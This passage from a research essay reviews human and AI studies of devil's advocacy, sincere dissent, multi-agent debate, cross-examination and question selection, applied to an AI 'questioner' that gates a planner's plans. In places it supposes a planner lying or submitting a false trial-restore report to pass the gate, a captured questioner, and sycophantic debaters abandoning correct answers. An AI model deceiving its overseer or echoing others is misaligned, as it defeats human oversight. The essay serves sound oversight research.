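Placation also can't occur in the experiments with written reports, because the consultant's report arrives complete and nobody has to persuade its author. Group devil's advocacy is closer to an approval gate, since the discussion continues until both sides accept the plan. But better average plans don't show whether advocates ever accepted an unsound reply, and none of these studies tested that separately. Simko suspects that people in real companies would attack a plan half-heartedly if they thought top management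 liked it, which would be a form of capture.

The comparisons between critiques and counter-plans therefore mostly test the effects of arguing. They suggest that a checker can help without offering its own plan, but not that it can help without stating objections. Schweiger and Sandberg saw this gap and called for research on whether particular parts of the process, including critical questioning, affect decisions. Researchers could start by giving some planners an objection as a statement, others the same objection as a question, and a third group only encouragement.

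The devil's advocates in an experiment by Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), reported in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, came closer to asking questions. The experiment used a murder mystery that the psychologist Garold Stasser had designed to study how groups share information. Each group member has a critical clue that the others lack, and the group can identify the culprit only by combining the clues. Groups often fail because people tend not to share or discuss what only they know. In an earlier study with the mystery, Stasser had found that individuals did better than groups, as Roberto (2012) explains in *Devil's Advocates*.

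Waddell and colleagues gave groups a murder mystery to solve and appointed one member of some groups as devil's advocate. They told this member to question the group's assumptions, probe its reasoning and get the others to look at the case in new ways. These groups made better decisions than groups that discussed the mystery freely. The solution to a murder mystery is right or wrong, so the result doesn't depend on judges, who might rate a plan highly merely because it reads well.

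But the advocate was also a group member with their own clue, and could state it or argue for a suspect. When a reader asked about the advocates' methods, Roberto replied that the researchers had not observed the advocates, so they may have asked mostly questions or hardly any. Groups with an advocate had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. Waddell and colleagues also warn that the benefit may be smaller when the information members need is more deeply hidden.

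Roberto added that in other research he had found advocates more effective when they got people to explore new options than when they only criticized existing ones. This gives some support to Mitroff's side of the dispute, and a questioner can encourage people to explore new options without breaking its rules. It can ask what other ways of roasting more coffee the planner has considered, though it isn't allowed to tell the coffee roaster to rent capacity from a competitor.

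## Assigned objectors and sincere ones

The advocates in the business experiments objected because a researcher had told them to. A questioner is in much the same position. In *Socrates*, its instructions required it to question every plan, even if it found nothing wrong. If people discount objections from someone who was assigned to object, a planner might discount assigned questions for the same reason.

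### The same arguments from a believer and a role-player

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her students tested this on people in two experiments, which she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, participants in groups of four, separated by partitions, discussed a personal injury case by computer and had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering. The researchers chose a case in which people favoured a low award, and every participant started below $150,000.

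Participants saw scripted messages from the rest of the group. In some groups nobody disagreed. In others, one member argued for a high award, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate made identical arguments.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter generally had the most ideas of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts in favour of the position they already held, an effect psychologists call bolstering.

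The second experiment, reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants knew that one advocate believed the case she was arguing and that another believed the opposite, but they did not know what the third believed. In every condition, an accomplice typed the same comments during eight rounds of discussion about a management problem. Participants then suggested as many solutions as they could.

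People who had faced the sincere dissenter suggested more solutions, and more creative ones, than those who had faced an advocate. The kind of advocate made no difference. Even the advocate whom everyone knew to be arguing her real opinion was less useful than a dissenter who said the same things without being asked.

Part of the explanation could be that a voluntary objection is itself evidence. By Bayes' rule,

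odds of a fault after an objection = odds before × P(objection | fault) / P(objection | no fault).

A reviewer who speaks up only when worried is more likely to object to a faulty plan than to a sound one, so the objection itself is evidence of a fault. An assigned advocate objects either way, so only the content of the objection matters. But this can't be the full explanation, because participants knew that one of the advocates really disagreed, and that still didn't help. Nemeth's explanation is that people respond differently to someone they know is playing a role, even when the words match that person's beliefs, because nobody can persuade a role-player to change position.

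The "sincere" dissenters were also staged. One was a program and the other was an accomplice with a script, so the experiments varied only what participants believed about the dissenter. The equivalent for a planner is what it has been told, or has worked out, about its questioner.

Nemeth writes that devil's advocates do the reverse of what people hope, which is a stronger conclusion than these results allow. She compared the bolstering prompted by devil's advocates with that prompted by sincere dissenters. An advocate who prompts more bolstering than a sincere dissenter may still be better than no objector, as the business experiments suggest. She also measured people's thoughts and the number and quality of the solutions they suggested, but not whether anyone made a better decision.

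Bolstering would still be a serious problem for a questioner because it looks like an answer. When the planner was asked about restoring the backup, it mentioned encryption and a second region, which gave it more reasons to trust its plan but tested nothing. A planner that knows the questioner challenges every plan has little reason to take a question as a sign of trouble. Nemeth's participants did not have to reply, while the approval gate requires the planner to, but a list of reassurances may be enough to get the plan approved.

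In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Schlitz asks Nemeth about an investment firm called Finchwood Capital, whose practice Nemeth considers the closest substitute for a real dissenter. After the firm's staff decide to buy a stock, they spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, and then answer questions about it. A questioner could similarly prompt a planning agent to build the case against its own plan by asking, "What is the strongest case against moving the database this month?" Nemeth presents the memo as a promising practice but gives no experimental results for it.

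### Groups that already disagree

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, studied unscripted disagreement. Three-person groups of students chose an airline pilot from four candidates, each with ten attributes. The best candidate had seven good attributes and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. As in the murder mystery that Waddell and colleagues used, no member had all the information. Each student saw only six attributes per candidate, selected so that the best pilot looked worse than the rest.

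Each student first chose a candidate alone. The researchers then sorted the students into groups by these choices, and each group had to reach a unanimous decision.

| Members' choices before the discussion | Groups that chose the best pilot |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
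| Comparison groups in which every member saw all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Every group had the facts it needed, because its members together held all 40 attributes. But the like-minded groups talked for 15 minutes on average and mentioned 54% of the information, while the groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes and mentioned 71%. One like-minded group compared preferences and chose a pilot without mentioning any attributes. Disagreement made people go through more of the evidence, so even a dissenter who was wrong could lead the group to the right answer.

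The difference between 7% and 26% is only just statistically significant (p = 0.044), and an earlier experiment by Stasser and Titus found no benefit from disagreement. The larger increase to 62% has stronger statistical support but is harder to interpret, because a student who picked the best pilot from misleading information argued for that pilot in the discussion and may also have been a better judge.

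Schulz-Hardt and colleagues did not test groups with an assigned advocate. Their statistical analysis suggests that disagreement between members who were wrong helped mainly by making the discussion more intense. If so, an assigned questioner that keeps a planner going through the evidence might provide some of the same benefit.

Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) combined sincere and assigned dissent in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*. Escalation of commitment means persisting with a losing course of action or putting more into it. Participants first said individually how they would divide money between two alternatives. The researchers then formed three-person groups whose members either agreed or disagreed, and in some groups of each type they had one member play devil's advocate. Over several decisions, escalation fell in the groups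 that already disagreed and had an advocate.

One possible reason is that the procedure gave members with doubts a chance to express them. In a group where everyone agrees, the advocate has to invent doubts that nobody holds. Less escalation isn't always an improvement, though, since an investment that has lost money may still have good prospects.

The three studies support looking for people who already disagree before assigning anyone to argue the other side. They also leave a role for an assigned advocate who gets existing disagreements heard. They don't show that assigned advocates are useless when everyone agrees, and Schwenk's meta-analysis can't settle that either, because both methods it compared use assigned opponents.

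A company could easily apply this to agents. Before the planner presents its plan, the company could ask several models whether to move the database all at once or in stages. If the planner chooses to move it all at once, the company could appoint a model that preferred stages as the questioner. That model would still only ask questions, but it would have disagreed with the planner's choice before it was appointed.

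Some researchers have had an AI agent play devil's advocate in human groups. One reason, according to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), is that people argue less persuasively for things they don't believe, and colleagues may dislike someone who constantly objects. The paper cites an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which an AI devil's advocate could improve a group's risk predictions under the right conditions.

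*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an AI advocate that passes on real objections. Junior members of a group message it privately, and it rephrases their dissent as its own. This protects the junior members, but if Nemeth is right, their objections may lose force when they seem to come from an agent whose job is to object.

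### A catfish among medical agents

When several language models discuss a problem, they often agree too soon. In *Silence is Not Consensus*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined two existing systems in which AI agents with different medical specialities answer exam questions as a team. On hard questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, the agents reached an answer without any real discussion more than 60% of the time, which the researchers call silent agreement.

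Their remedy is the Catfish agent, named after the story that a catfish in a tank of sardines keeps them moving and alive. A moderator first rates the difficulty of the case. On easy cases, the Catfish agent only comments on the moderator's diagnosis. On harder ones, it joins a team of specialists and watches for weak reasoning or missed diagnoses. On the hardest, it moves between teams and picks its own medical role. It also adjusts its tone to how readily the others agree, using gentle prompts, probing questions or open challenges.

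The middle setting is close to what a questioner does, but the Catfish agent can also make claims and propose answers. In one example, a team was planning to give a patient with kidney disease a drug other than amlodipine. The Catfish agent warned that the patient's blood pressure was still too high, recommended adding amlodipine, and asked how the team would reach its target safely. The team switched to amlodipine, but the example doesn't show whether the question or the recommendation caused the switch.

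When every agent ran on GPT-4o, accuracy on the hard MedQA questions was 36% without the Catfish agent and 50% with it. It was 45% with a Catfish agent that didn't adjust its tone. Silent agreement fell from 21 of 34 medium-difficulty cases to 6 of 35, although some of that drop is to be expected when one agent is assigned to speak up.

Silence may also matter less than the researchers think. In one of the older systems, silent agreement occurred on 64.0% of the MedQA questions and in 61.9% of the failures, so the agents were no more likely to be wrong when they were silent. In the other, the figures were 61.0% and 68.1%, which suggests some harm.

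Wang and colleagues also report results for a lone model that criticises and revises its own answer. Averaged over nine sets of hard questions, GPT-4o scored 18.0% when it simply answered, 26.9% with self-criticism and 32.8% as a team with the Catfish agent. Self-criticism therefore achieved about 60% of the team's gain. The team's largest advantage over self-criticism was on PubMedQA, where it scored 37% against 13%, but random guessing would score about 33% because those questions have only three possible answers. The questions were chosen partly because models did badly on them, so even a capable model can score below chance. Without PubMedQA, self-criticism achieved about 72% of the team's gain.

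These models are old. The improvement from 36% to 50% may well be real, but the team used many more model calls than a single agent does, and no experiment tested a team with an extra agent that spoke as often as the Catfish agent but did not disagree.

### Advocates that change sides

The Catfish agent can choose when to object. Other systems assign each model a fixed side, and *When Roles Fail* (Dietrich, 2026) tested whether models stay on it. In Dietrich's system, one model evaluates a political statement critically, another charitably and a third neutrally. Each receives a fact-check of the statement, scores the statement's factual quality from −2 to +2, and explains its evaluation. Another model, Mistral Large, then read each explanation and decided which side it took.

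He tested the charitable and critical roles separately on 30 statements, with five runs of each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the charitable advocate and Gemini 2.5 Flash the critical one.

| Factual score given by the advocate | Charitable advocate kept its side | Critical advocate kept its side |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | no cases | 100% of 22 |
| −1 | 0% of 75 | 78% of 72 |
| 0 | 51% of 35 | 0% of 2 |
| +1 | 100% of 40 | 0% of 32 |
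| +2 | no cases | 0% of 22 |

Neither the critic nor the charitable advocate ever kept its side when the facts opposed it, and when the facts supported them, the charitable advocate was the more consistent of the two. Dietrich concludes that the critical role holds up better, because at a score of −1 the critic kept its side 78% of the time and the charitable advocate never did. That comparison is unfair because a score of −1 means that the facts count against the statement, which favors the critic.

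The advocates also set the factual scores themselves. If a model's output is harsh, it may include both a low score and a harsh explanation, and the table then partly measures the same harshness twice. Because different models played the two roles, the table also can't separate the difficulty of a role from the habits of the model playing it.

Those habits seem to matter a lot. When Mistral Large played the charitable advocate, it kept its side 67% of the time, compared with 39% for Claude. Even when it had scored the statement −1, it kept its side 31% of the time. However, Mistral Large also judged which side each explanation took. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), six agents voted on the provisions of a constitution, including one called Hegemon that had an adversarial role. Hegemon voted against 94% of provisions when a model from Z-AI played it, and against none in four sessions when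 a Mistral model did. Mistral Large may have kept to the charitable role because Mistral's models tend to be agreeable, rather than because they are especially faithful to their roles.

Dietrich's system needs someone to speak for each side, so changing sides is a fault there. In an approval gate it is partly desirable, because a sincere critic would also drop its objections when the facts support the plan. But the questioner gets its facts from the planner, whereas Dietrich's advocates received a fact-check from a source other than whoever made the statement. A false report of a trial restore might therefore be enough to make the questioner drop its objections.

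### Peacemakers and troublemakers

A designer can also make a model more or less willing to disagree without assigning it a position to defend. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) wrote instructions for eight personas, ranging from a "troublemaker" (level 1) that reasons independently and is willing to disagree to a "peacemaker" (level 8) that puts harmony ahead of accuracy. They then had pairs of agents debate multiple-choice questions for five rounds, trying every combination of levels.

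The experiments used two models, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B. The table gives results for CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. The lone model is Qwen, the better of the two.

| Pair | Lone model | Pair without personas | Worst combination | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Qwen | 85.50% | 83.62% | 81.98% | 83.87% |
| Qwen and Llama | 85.50% | 81.00% | 78.95% | 82.06% |

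The best personas improved the first pair by about a quarter of a point and the second by about one point, but neither pair did as well as Qwen answering alone. These gains are probably too high, because the researchers tried 45 combinations for the first pair and 81 for the second, and the best result from that many is partly luck. The largest gap between best and worst was 5.9 points, when Qwen and Llama debated harder questions from a test called MMLU Pro.

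Yao and colleagues recommend mixing peacemakers with troublemakers, so that the agents challenge each other but can still be persuaded. Their results only partly support this, since two troublemakers did best when Qwen and Llama debated CommonsenseQA questions. The results better support their warning against pairs of peacemakers, which did worst when Qwen debated itself. Another model gave higher sycophancy ratings to debaters that abandoned correct answers more often (the correlation was 0.90), which suggests that many of them were echoing their opponent instead of rethinking the question.

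The researchers also varied the persona of the judge that chose between the debaters' answers, and accuracy hardly changed. Telling a questioner to be tougher may therefore do less than its designer hopes, although deciding whether to approve a plan is a different task from choosing between answers.

### What sincerity could mean for a model

The experiments on people point to two things a designer can test without settling the hard question of whether a language model believes anything. Nemeth varied what the audience thought of the dissenter, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues selected people who had disagreed before the discussion began. By the second standard, a model's objection is sincere if the model would have raised it without being told to object. A researcher could check this by showing the same plan to several fresh copies of the model with neutral instructions and asking whether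 they would approve it. If nearly all of them would, the objection probably came from the assigned role.

The most obvious way to get real disagreement is to use a differently trained model, but Yao and colleagues found mixed results. Without personas or a judge, a Qwen and a Llama did worse than two Qwens on both MMLU Pro and CommonsenseQA. Two Qwens and a Llama did slightly better than three Qwens, with 73.0% against 72.1% on MMLU Pro and 85.9% against 85.6% on CommonsenseQA. Llama was also the weaker model, so these comparisons don't separate the benefit of a different perspective from the harm of adding a worse debater.

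Different information may be a better source of disagreement, since it gives the questioner a reason for its doubts. The questioner in *Socrates* had different information because it remembered experiments that each new planner had not seen. A company could give its questioner the reports on earlier migrations that went wrong. But the students choosing a pilot all had different information, and the like-minded groups still failed to share it. The questioner would also need to form a different view of the plan, or at least ask about points where its information conflicts with the planner's account.

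A different objective could also help, depending on what it rewards. A questioner rewarded for objecting would object even to sound plans, as an assigned advocate does, while one rewarded whenever a plan goes ahead would share the planner's interest in approval. Rewarding correct decisions would make more sense, which could be done by running both approved and rejected plans on a test server and checking which ones fail. Polezhaev and colleagues trained their small adviser on outcomes in a similar way, but rewarded it for the agent's success rather than for judging plans correctly.

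To test whether a questioner's sincerity affects planners, researchers could repeat Nemeth's experiment with agents. They would give every planner the same written questions about a plan with a known fault. They would tell some planners that the questioner challenges every plan, tell others that it had read this plan and disagreed with it, and tell the rest nothing about it. If all three groups repaired the fault equally often, Nemeth's finding would not carry over to planners. If planners repaired it more often when they thought the disagreement was real, a designer could tell every planner that it was. That might work once, as it did in Nemeth's experiments, but a planner that remembers earlier discussions would notice that the questioner supposedly disagreed with every plan.

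For the questioner, researchers could adapt the test for capture, which compares verdicts on sound and faulty plans. Let

D = P(rejects | faulty plan) − P(rejects | sound plan),

where a rejection means that the questioner still withholds approval after hearing the planner's answers. A role-player that rejects everything has a D of zero, and so does a captured questioner that approves everything. Researchers could compare models that had disagreed with a plan beforehand with copies of the same models that had merely received the job, without telling the planner which was which. If the first group had a higher D, that would be evidence that prior disagreement makes a questioner's verdicts more informative. A questioner that rejects 90% of faulty plans and 80% of sound ones has a D of only 10 percentage points, even if it means every word.

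## Finding errors by asking: cross-examination and the choice of questions

To reject faulty plans more often than sound ones, a questioner must tell them apart using only the planner's words. In *Socrates*, questions exposed leaked data because the planner went back to its files. But a questioner can also find a mistake without anyone looking anything up, by asking about several things that must agree if the plan is sound and checking whether the answers agree.

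Suppose the planner says that one engineer can move the database in six hours on Saturday night by copying the tables, then checking the copy, then switching the application over. The questioner asks how long each step takes. The planner replies that the copying runs by itself for three hours, the checks take an engineer four hours, and the switch takes one. In that order, the move takes

3 + 4 + 1 = 8 hours.

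A second engineer could halve the checking time and bring the total down to six hours. Or a single engineer could check each table as it arrives and finish in a little over five hours. So any two of the planner's claims about duration, staffing and order can be true, but not all three.

The questioner needed only addition to find this, but addition doesn't show which claim is wrong or whether the planner misjudged one of the steps, so the questioner has to ask how eight hours of work fit into six. If the planner replies that the checks will take only two hours after all, that removes the contradiction but may not improve the plan.

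This method works even when nobody knows the right answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for answers that broke simple rules. A chess engine gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to his or her record. A questioner less capable than its planner could notice either problem, because it would need to know only the rule.

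### One model examines another

In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) built an early version of this for factual claims. An examiner model writes questions about a one-sentence claim made by another model, the examinee, which answers them one at a time. The examiner may then ask follow-up questions, for up to five rounds, before it declares the claim correct or incorrect. A claim also counts as rejected if the examiner reaches no clear verdict, which happened 9% to 15% of the time.

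In one example, the examinee had claimed that the Greek god of marriage was Hera. When the examiner asked who the god of marriage was, the examinee answered Hymenaeus. It described Hera as the goddess of marriage, childbirth and family. The examiner rejected the original claim.

The researchers took 1,000 questions from each of four sets. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, Natural Questions contains real users' queries, and LAMA and PopQA contain questions made from simple facts. The table shows the results when GPT-3 played both roles. Precision is the share of rejected claims that were false, and recall is the share of false claims that the examiner rejected. The share of true claims rejected is calculated from the other figures.

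| Question set | Claims that were true | Precision | Recall | True claims rejected | Recall of "Are you sure?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 79.8% | 78.8% | 69.9% | 5% | 17.9% |
| TriviaQA | 74.2% | 81.6% | 64.6% | 5% | 19.8% |
| Natural Questions | 50.1% | 70.5% | 66.6% | 28% | 20.7% |
| PopQA | 43.9% | 75.5% | 69.1% | 29% | 22.7% |

Cross-examination caught about two-thirds of the false claims, while asking GPT-3 whether it was sure caught about a fifth. But on the two sets where GPT-3 was least accurate, the examiner also rejected more than a quarter of the true claims. Cross-examination's D (the rejection rate for faulty work minus the rate for sound work, as defined in the previous section) is 60 to 65 percentage points on the first two sets and about 40 on the others. For "Are you sure?", D is between 13 and 18.

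Cohen and colleagues credit the follow-up questions with much of this success. On Natural Questions, a combined score of precision and recall fell from 78.0 to 68.3 without them. However, repeating the examination helped more than adding follow-ups to it. The 78.0 comes from examining each claim three times and taking a majority vote. The three examinations differed only in their follow-up questions, so removing those also made the vote pointless. A single examination scored 68.5 with follow-ups, almost the same as without. On the other three sets, follow-ups added between 0.4 and 3.9 points to a single examination.

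The examiner may also have relied on what it already knew. When ChatGPT examined the weaker LLaMA-7B, it caught 66% to 74% of the false claims, but it could have recognised many of them without asking anything. The experiments never had the examiner judge claims without asking questions first, so it's unclear how well an examiner with no knowledge of the subject would do.

The examinee also had nothing to gain from having its answers accepted. In another test, the researchers had models make up false answers, and ChatGPT rejected 84% to 98% of them. This is weak evidence about whether questioning would catch a planner that lies to pass an approval gate, because the examinee had no reason to keep up the lie. Some of the false answers were also absurd, such as a claim that Fontenay is in Antarctica.

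### Writing down the expected answer first

In *Cross-Examiner*, Villa, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe a system that takes a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, along with its explanation, and breaks the text into short statements with a subject, a verb and an object. It turns statements that share a subject or lead from one to another into a yes-or-no question. Before asking the question, it records the answer a consistent model would give, and it counts any other answer as an inconsistency. Without an expected answer set in advance, an examiner can find a reason to accept almost any answer.

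A questioner could do the same with the planner's assurance that last night's backup will cover any mishap. It could ask, "If the move fails, will that backup contain the orders that customers placed this afternoon?" The answer must be no, because the backup was made before those orders were placed, so the assurance is false.

Eight annotators scored the questions from 0 to 4. A question got a 4 if it was a coherent yes-or-no question that could reveal a contradiction and the system had recorded the right expected answer. The best version of Cross-Examiner earned a 4 in 18 of 40 attempts (45.0%), compared with 23 of 60 (38.3%) for the best language model working without the extra steps. That difference could easily be due to chance. Cross-Examiner produced no question in 12 of its 40 attempts. Among the questions that were produced, 64% of Cross-Examiner's earned a 4, compared with 41% of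 the language model's.

Villa and colleagues tested only 20 explanations, all from one model answering questions about social bias. They scored the questions but didn't report how many contradictions the questions uncovered. The system also misses an obvious inconsistency, when an explanation doesn't match the answer it is meant to support. In the paper's main example, one guest at a charity dinner is donating auction items and another is handing out flyers, and the model has to say which one is giving. It explains that the donor is giving items and then picks the other guest.

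### Consistent mistakes and muddled truths

A false claim passes if the examinee's other answers agree with it. In *LM vs LM*, one examinee's claim was that an octahedron has eight corners. When asked how many corners an octahedron has, the examinee again answered eight, and added that three edges meet at each. An octahedron has six corners, with four edges meeting at each, so the examinee was describing a cube. Its answers were consistent because they came from the same mistake. Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations and found that the examinee had given at least one wrong answer in about 80% of the cases where a false claim passed.

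GitLab's engineers could likewise have described their daily backup in detail without contradicting themselves. Consistency questions are therefore better at catching faults in how the parts of a plan fit together than at catching a false belief that the whole plan depends on.

A planner can also keep its answers consistent because it can see its earlier answers. A company could make this harder by putting related questions to separate copies of the planner that cannot see one another's answers. If one copy answers that the checks take four hours and another answers two, at least one is wrong. This method would miss an error that all the copies share, because their answers would still agree.

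The opposite error is to reject a sound claim because the answers about it are confused. In about 45% of the cases where the examiner rejected a true claim, the examinee had answered one of the questions wrongly. In the experiments reported in *That's not what you said the first time*, people also gave many inconsistent accounts when they repeatedly tried to recall the same list of items. The details they reported inconsistently were less accurate, and people with more inconsistencies were also less accurate about the details they reported every time. So inconsistency is a good reason to doubt an account, but honest people are often inconsistent too. A questioner that finds a contradiction should ask about it before rejecting the plan.

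### Questions that change the plan

A questioner with a limited number of questions also has to choose which to ask. Many true and interesting answers would not change the plan.

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, define exactly when a fact matters. In one of their 43 planning tasks, an agent schedules door-to-door rides for two vehicles. In the company's records, vehicle 1 must return to the depot by 11:40, but today it must be back by 10:00, and vehicle 2 by 10:40. Only a person called the operator knows today's times, so the agent has to ask. Vehicle 1's new deadline changes the best plan. The researchers use the term "twin" for a fact like vehicle 2's deadline, which sounds just as important but leaves the best plan unchanged.

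To measure how much a fact matters, they give every plan a loss. An impossible plan has a loss of 1. For any other plan, the loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan, up to a maximum of 1. The value of asking about a fact is then

Δ = minₓ max{ℓ₀(x), ℓ₁(x)},

where x is a plan, ℓ₀ is its loss if the fact doesn't hold and ℓ₁ is its loss if it does. An agent that hasn't asked must choose one plan for both cases, and Δ is the most that the safest such plan can lose. If one plan is best in both cases, Δ is zero and the question cannot improve the decision. For vehicle 1, Δ is 0.353, so any plan that the agent makes without asking could turn out at least 35% worse than the best one.

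The value of a question also depends on what the agent already knows, so it can change in ways a fixed checklist would miss. Learning the time for vehicle 1 is worth only 0.007 once the agent knows all the other facts. Learning that each ride has a 25-minute limit is worth nothing to an agent that knows only the records, but 0.141 to one that knows everything else.

A fact can also greatly affect profit without being worth asking about. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best recipe. Asking about the price would therefore improve the profit forecast but not the recipe.

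Tang and colleagues tested four recent models, each with a simulated operator whose replies they had modelled on those of 19 people.

| Model | Questions per task | First plans that were impossible | Loss of first plan | Loss when told every fact | Plan-changing facts learned | Twins learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
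| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

The models planned well when they had all the facts, but they were poor at finding out which facts they lacked. The three models that regularly asked questions learned the plan-changing facts only 5 to 11 percentage points more often than the twins. On 17 larger tasks, this difference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task on these and learned 37% of the plan-changing facts and 39% of the twins.

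The rules of the test made asking harder than it often is in practice. The operator answered only questions about a specific object, so the agent learned nothing from asking "Is there anything else I should know?" A real dispatcher might have replied that vehicle 1 was due back early. The researchers also ran each model only once per task.

### Puzzles with a missing fact

Li, Kim and Wang (2025) had earlier tested a simpler version of the same skill in *QuestBench*. Most of their problems lacked exactly one necessary fact, and the model had to pick the right question from a list. In the planning problems, it had to find the shortest way to rearrange a set of blocks without knowing, for example, whether one block was on top of another.

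The best models of the time picked the right question in over 90% of the school mathematics problems, but in only 47% of the planning problems and 50% of the logic puzzles. They did worse on these only partly because they could not solve the problems. When Li and colleagues counted only the logic puzzles that a model could solve with all the facts, its score for choosing questions barely changed. The same restriction raised the best score on planning problems to 54%. The models also rarely recognised that they lacked a fact. When three leading models had the option of answering "not sure", they chose it on fewer than 5% of the planning problems, although 42% were missing a necessary fact.

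These planning scores are now out of date. By November 2025, according to *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), the strongest models had overtaken specialised planning software on difficult benchmarks. Choosing questions has proved harder. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the puzzles to as many as four missing facts and tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The original mathematics problems had become almost too easy to be a useful test, even with several facts missing. But when a logic puzzle lacked two facts, no model identified the right pair more than 40% of the time, and with three missing facts none got above 20%.

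The models usually detected that something was missing but underestimated how much. When two facts were missing, their estimates were too low more than four times as often as too high, and they often stopped asking before they had enough information. A bad first question did little harm if the second was good. For 12 of 14 models, the chance of eventually getting enough information was then within five percentage points of the chance after a good first question.

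### When the planner is the one answering

In all these tests of choosing questions, the planner asks and someone who has the facts answers. A questioner outside the work has to ask the planner, which may not have the facts. If the questioner asked when vehicle 1 was due back, the planner would look in the records and reply 11:40. A better question would be "Who confirmed that time today?", which could prompt the planner to check with the dispatcher.

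The definition of a plan-changing fact still applies, because it doesn't depend on who asks. But the scores for finding such facts probably overestimate how well an outside questioner would do. The agents in *From Questions to Decisions* had the full records and software for computing the best plan, yet they barely preferred plan-changing facts to others. A questioner with only a written summary has less to work with. It may also stop asking too early, as those agents did, and with an approval gate it would then approve plans too soon.

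The benefit of rejection carries over less well to an outside questioner. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, yet its average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 once the operator could reject its plans. But the operator's rejections were based on a check of each plan against the true facts, so they were informative in a way that an outside questioner's might not be.

*Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) comes closer to testing an outside questioner. Eleven models read passages from political debates and online discussions, and each wrote three questions per passage that could challenge its arguments. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced useful questions about 57% of the time. That is probably an underestimate, because the automatic scoring counted a question as not useful if it resembled none of the questions people had already rated. Half of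 the questions from two Qwen models followed one of two templates, such as asking what evidence the speaker has for a claim. Claude relied heavily on a similar template but was better at choosing which claim to put in it. A stock question can therefore work well if the questioner asks it about the right part of the plan. The models are old, and nobody answered their questions, so the test doesn't show whether a speaker could have evaded them.

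The wording of a question can make that easier. *LHAW* (2026) tested agents on long tasks with missing information and found that the most common fault in their questions was asking several things at once. An agent gathering information may lose little by this, but a planner that needs approval can answer only the easy part. For example, if asked whether the backup is recent and whether anyone has restored it, the planner can truthfully reply that the backup ran last night and leave the second question unanswered.

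## Judges who question a more capable expert

Unlike whoever answered the questions in those tests, a planner at an approval gate has something to gain from a particular verdict. The closest experiments to this situation use a set-up called consultancy, which comes from research on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

The consultant is a capable expert and the judge is less informed. The judge sees a question with two possible answers, one right and one wrong. The experimenter picks one at random, and the consultant has to argue for it even if it is wrong. The consultant makes its case, the judge asks about it, and the consultant replies. After a fixed number of rounds, usually three, the judge chooses an answer. The judge knows which answer the consultant is arguing for, but not whether it is right.

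Debate adds an equally capable expert who argues for the other answer. In each round, the debaters read the transcript, write their next arguments at the same time, and try to expose each other's mistakes. After the last round, the judge reads the full transcript and chooses an answer. In interactive debate, the judge may also question the debaters after each round.

A consultant is in much the same position as a planner that wants its plan approved whether or not it is sound. The main difference is that most planners believe in their plans, and far fewer than half of a capable planner's plans are faulty. But the even split makes the results easy to convert into D, the rejection rate for faulty work minus the rate for sound work. If the consultant is right half the time, then

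accuracy = ½ P(accepts | right) + ½ P(rejects | wrong) = ½ + D/2,

so D is twice the accuracy minus one. A judge who believes every consultant is right 50% of the time and has a D of zero.

### Stories the judge cannot read

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems through debate, in which two equally capable systems argue in front of a human judge. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie, so that both debaters would do best by telling the truth. In early tests, short debates between people did not make human judges significantly more accurate, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues recount in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024).

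In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, using a design that others have since copied. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the experts had read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge had not. The experts could show the judge certified quotations from it. Debate helped the judges when the debaters were skilled people, but not when GPT-4 debated.

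Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used GPT-4-Turbo for the experts, had it write 16 versions of each argument, and kept the most persuasive one. Each transcript could contain at most 900 words of argument, whether from one consultant or two debaters, so judges in debates did not have more to read.

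| Judge | No expert | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

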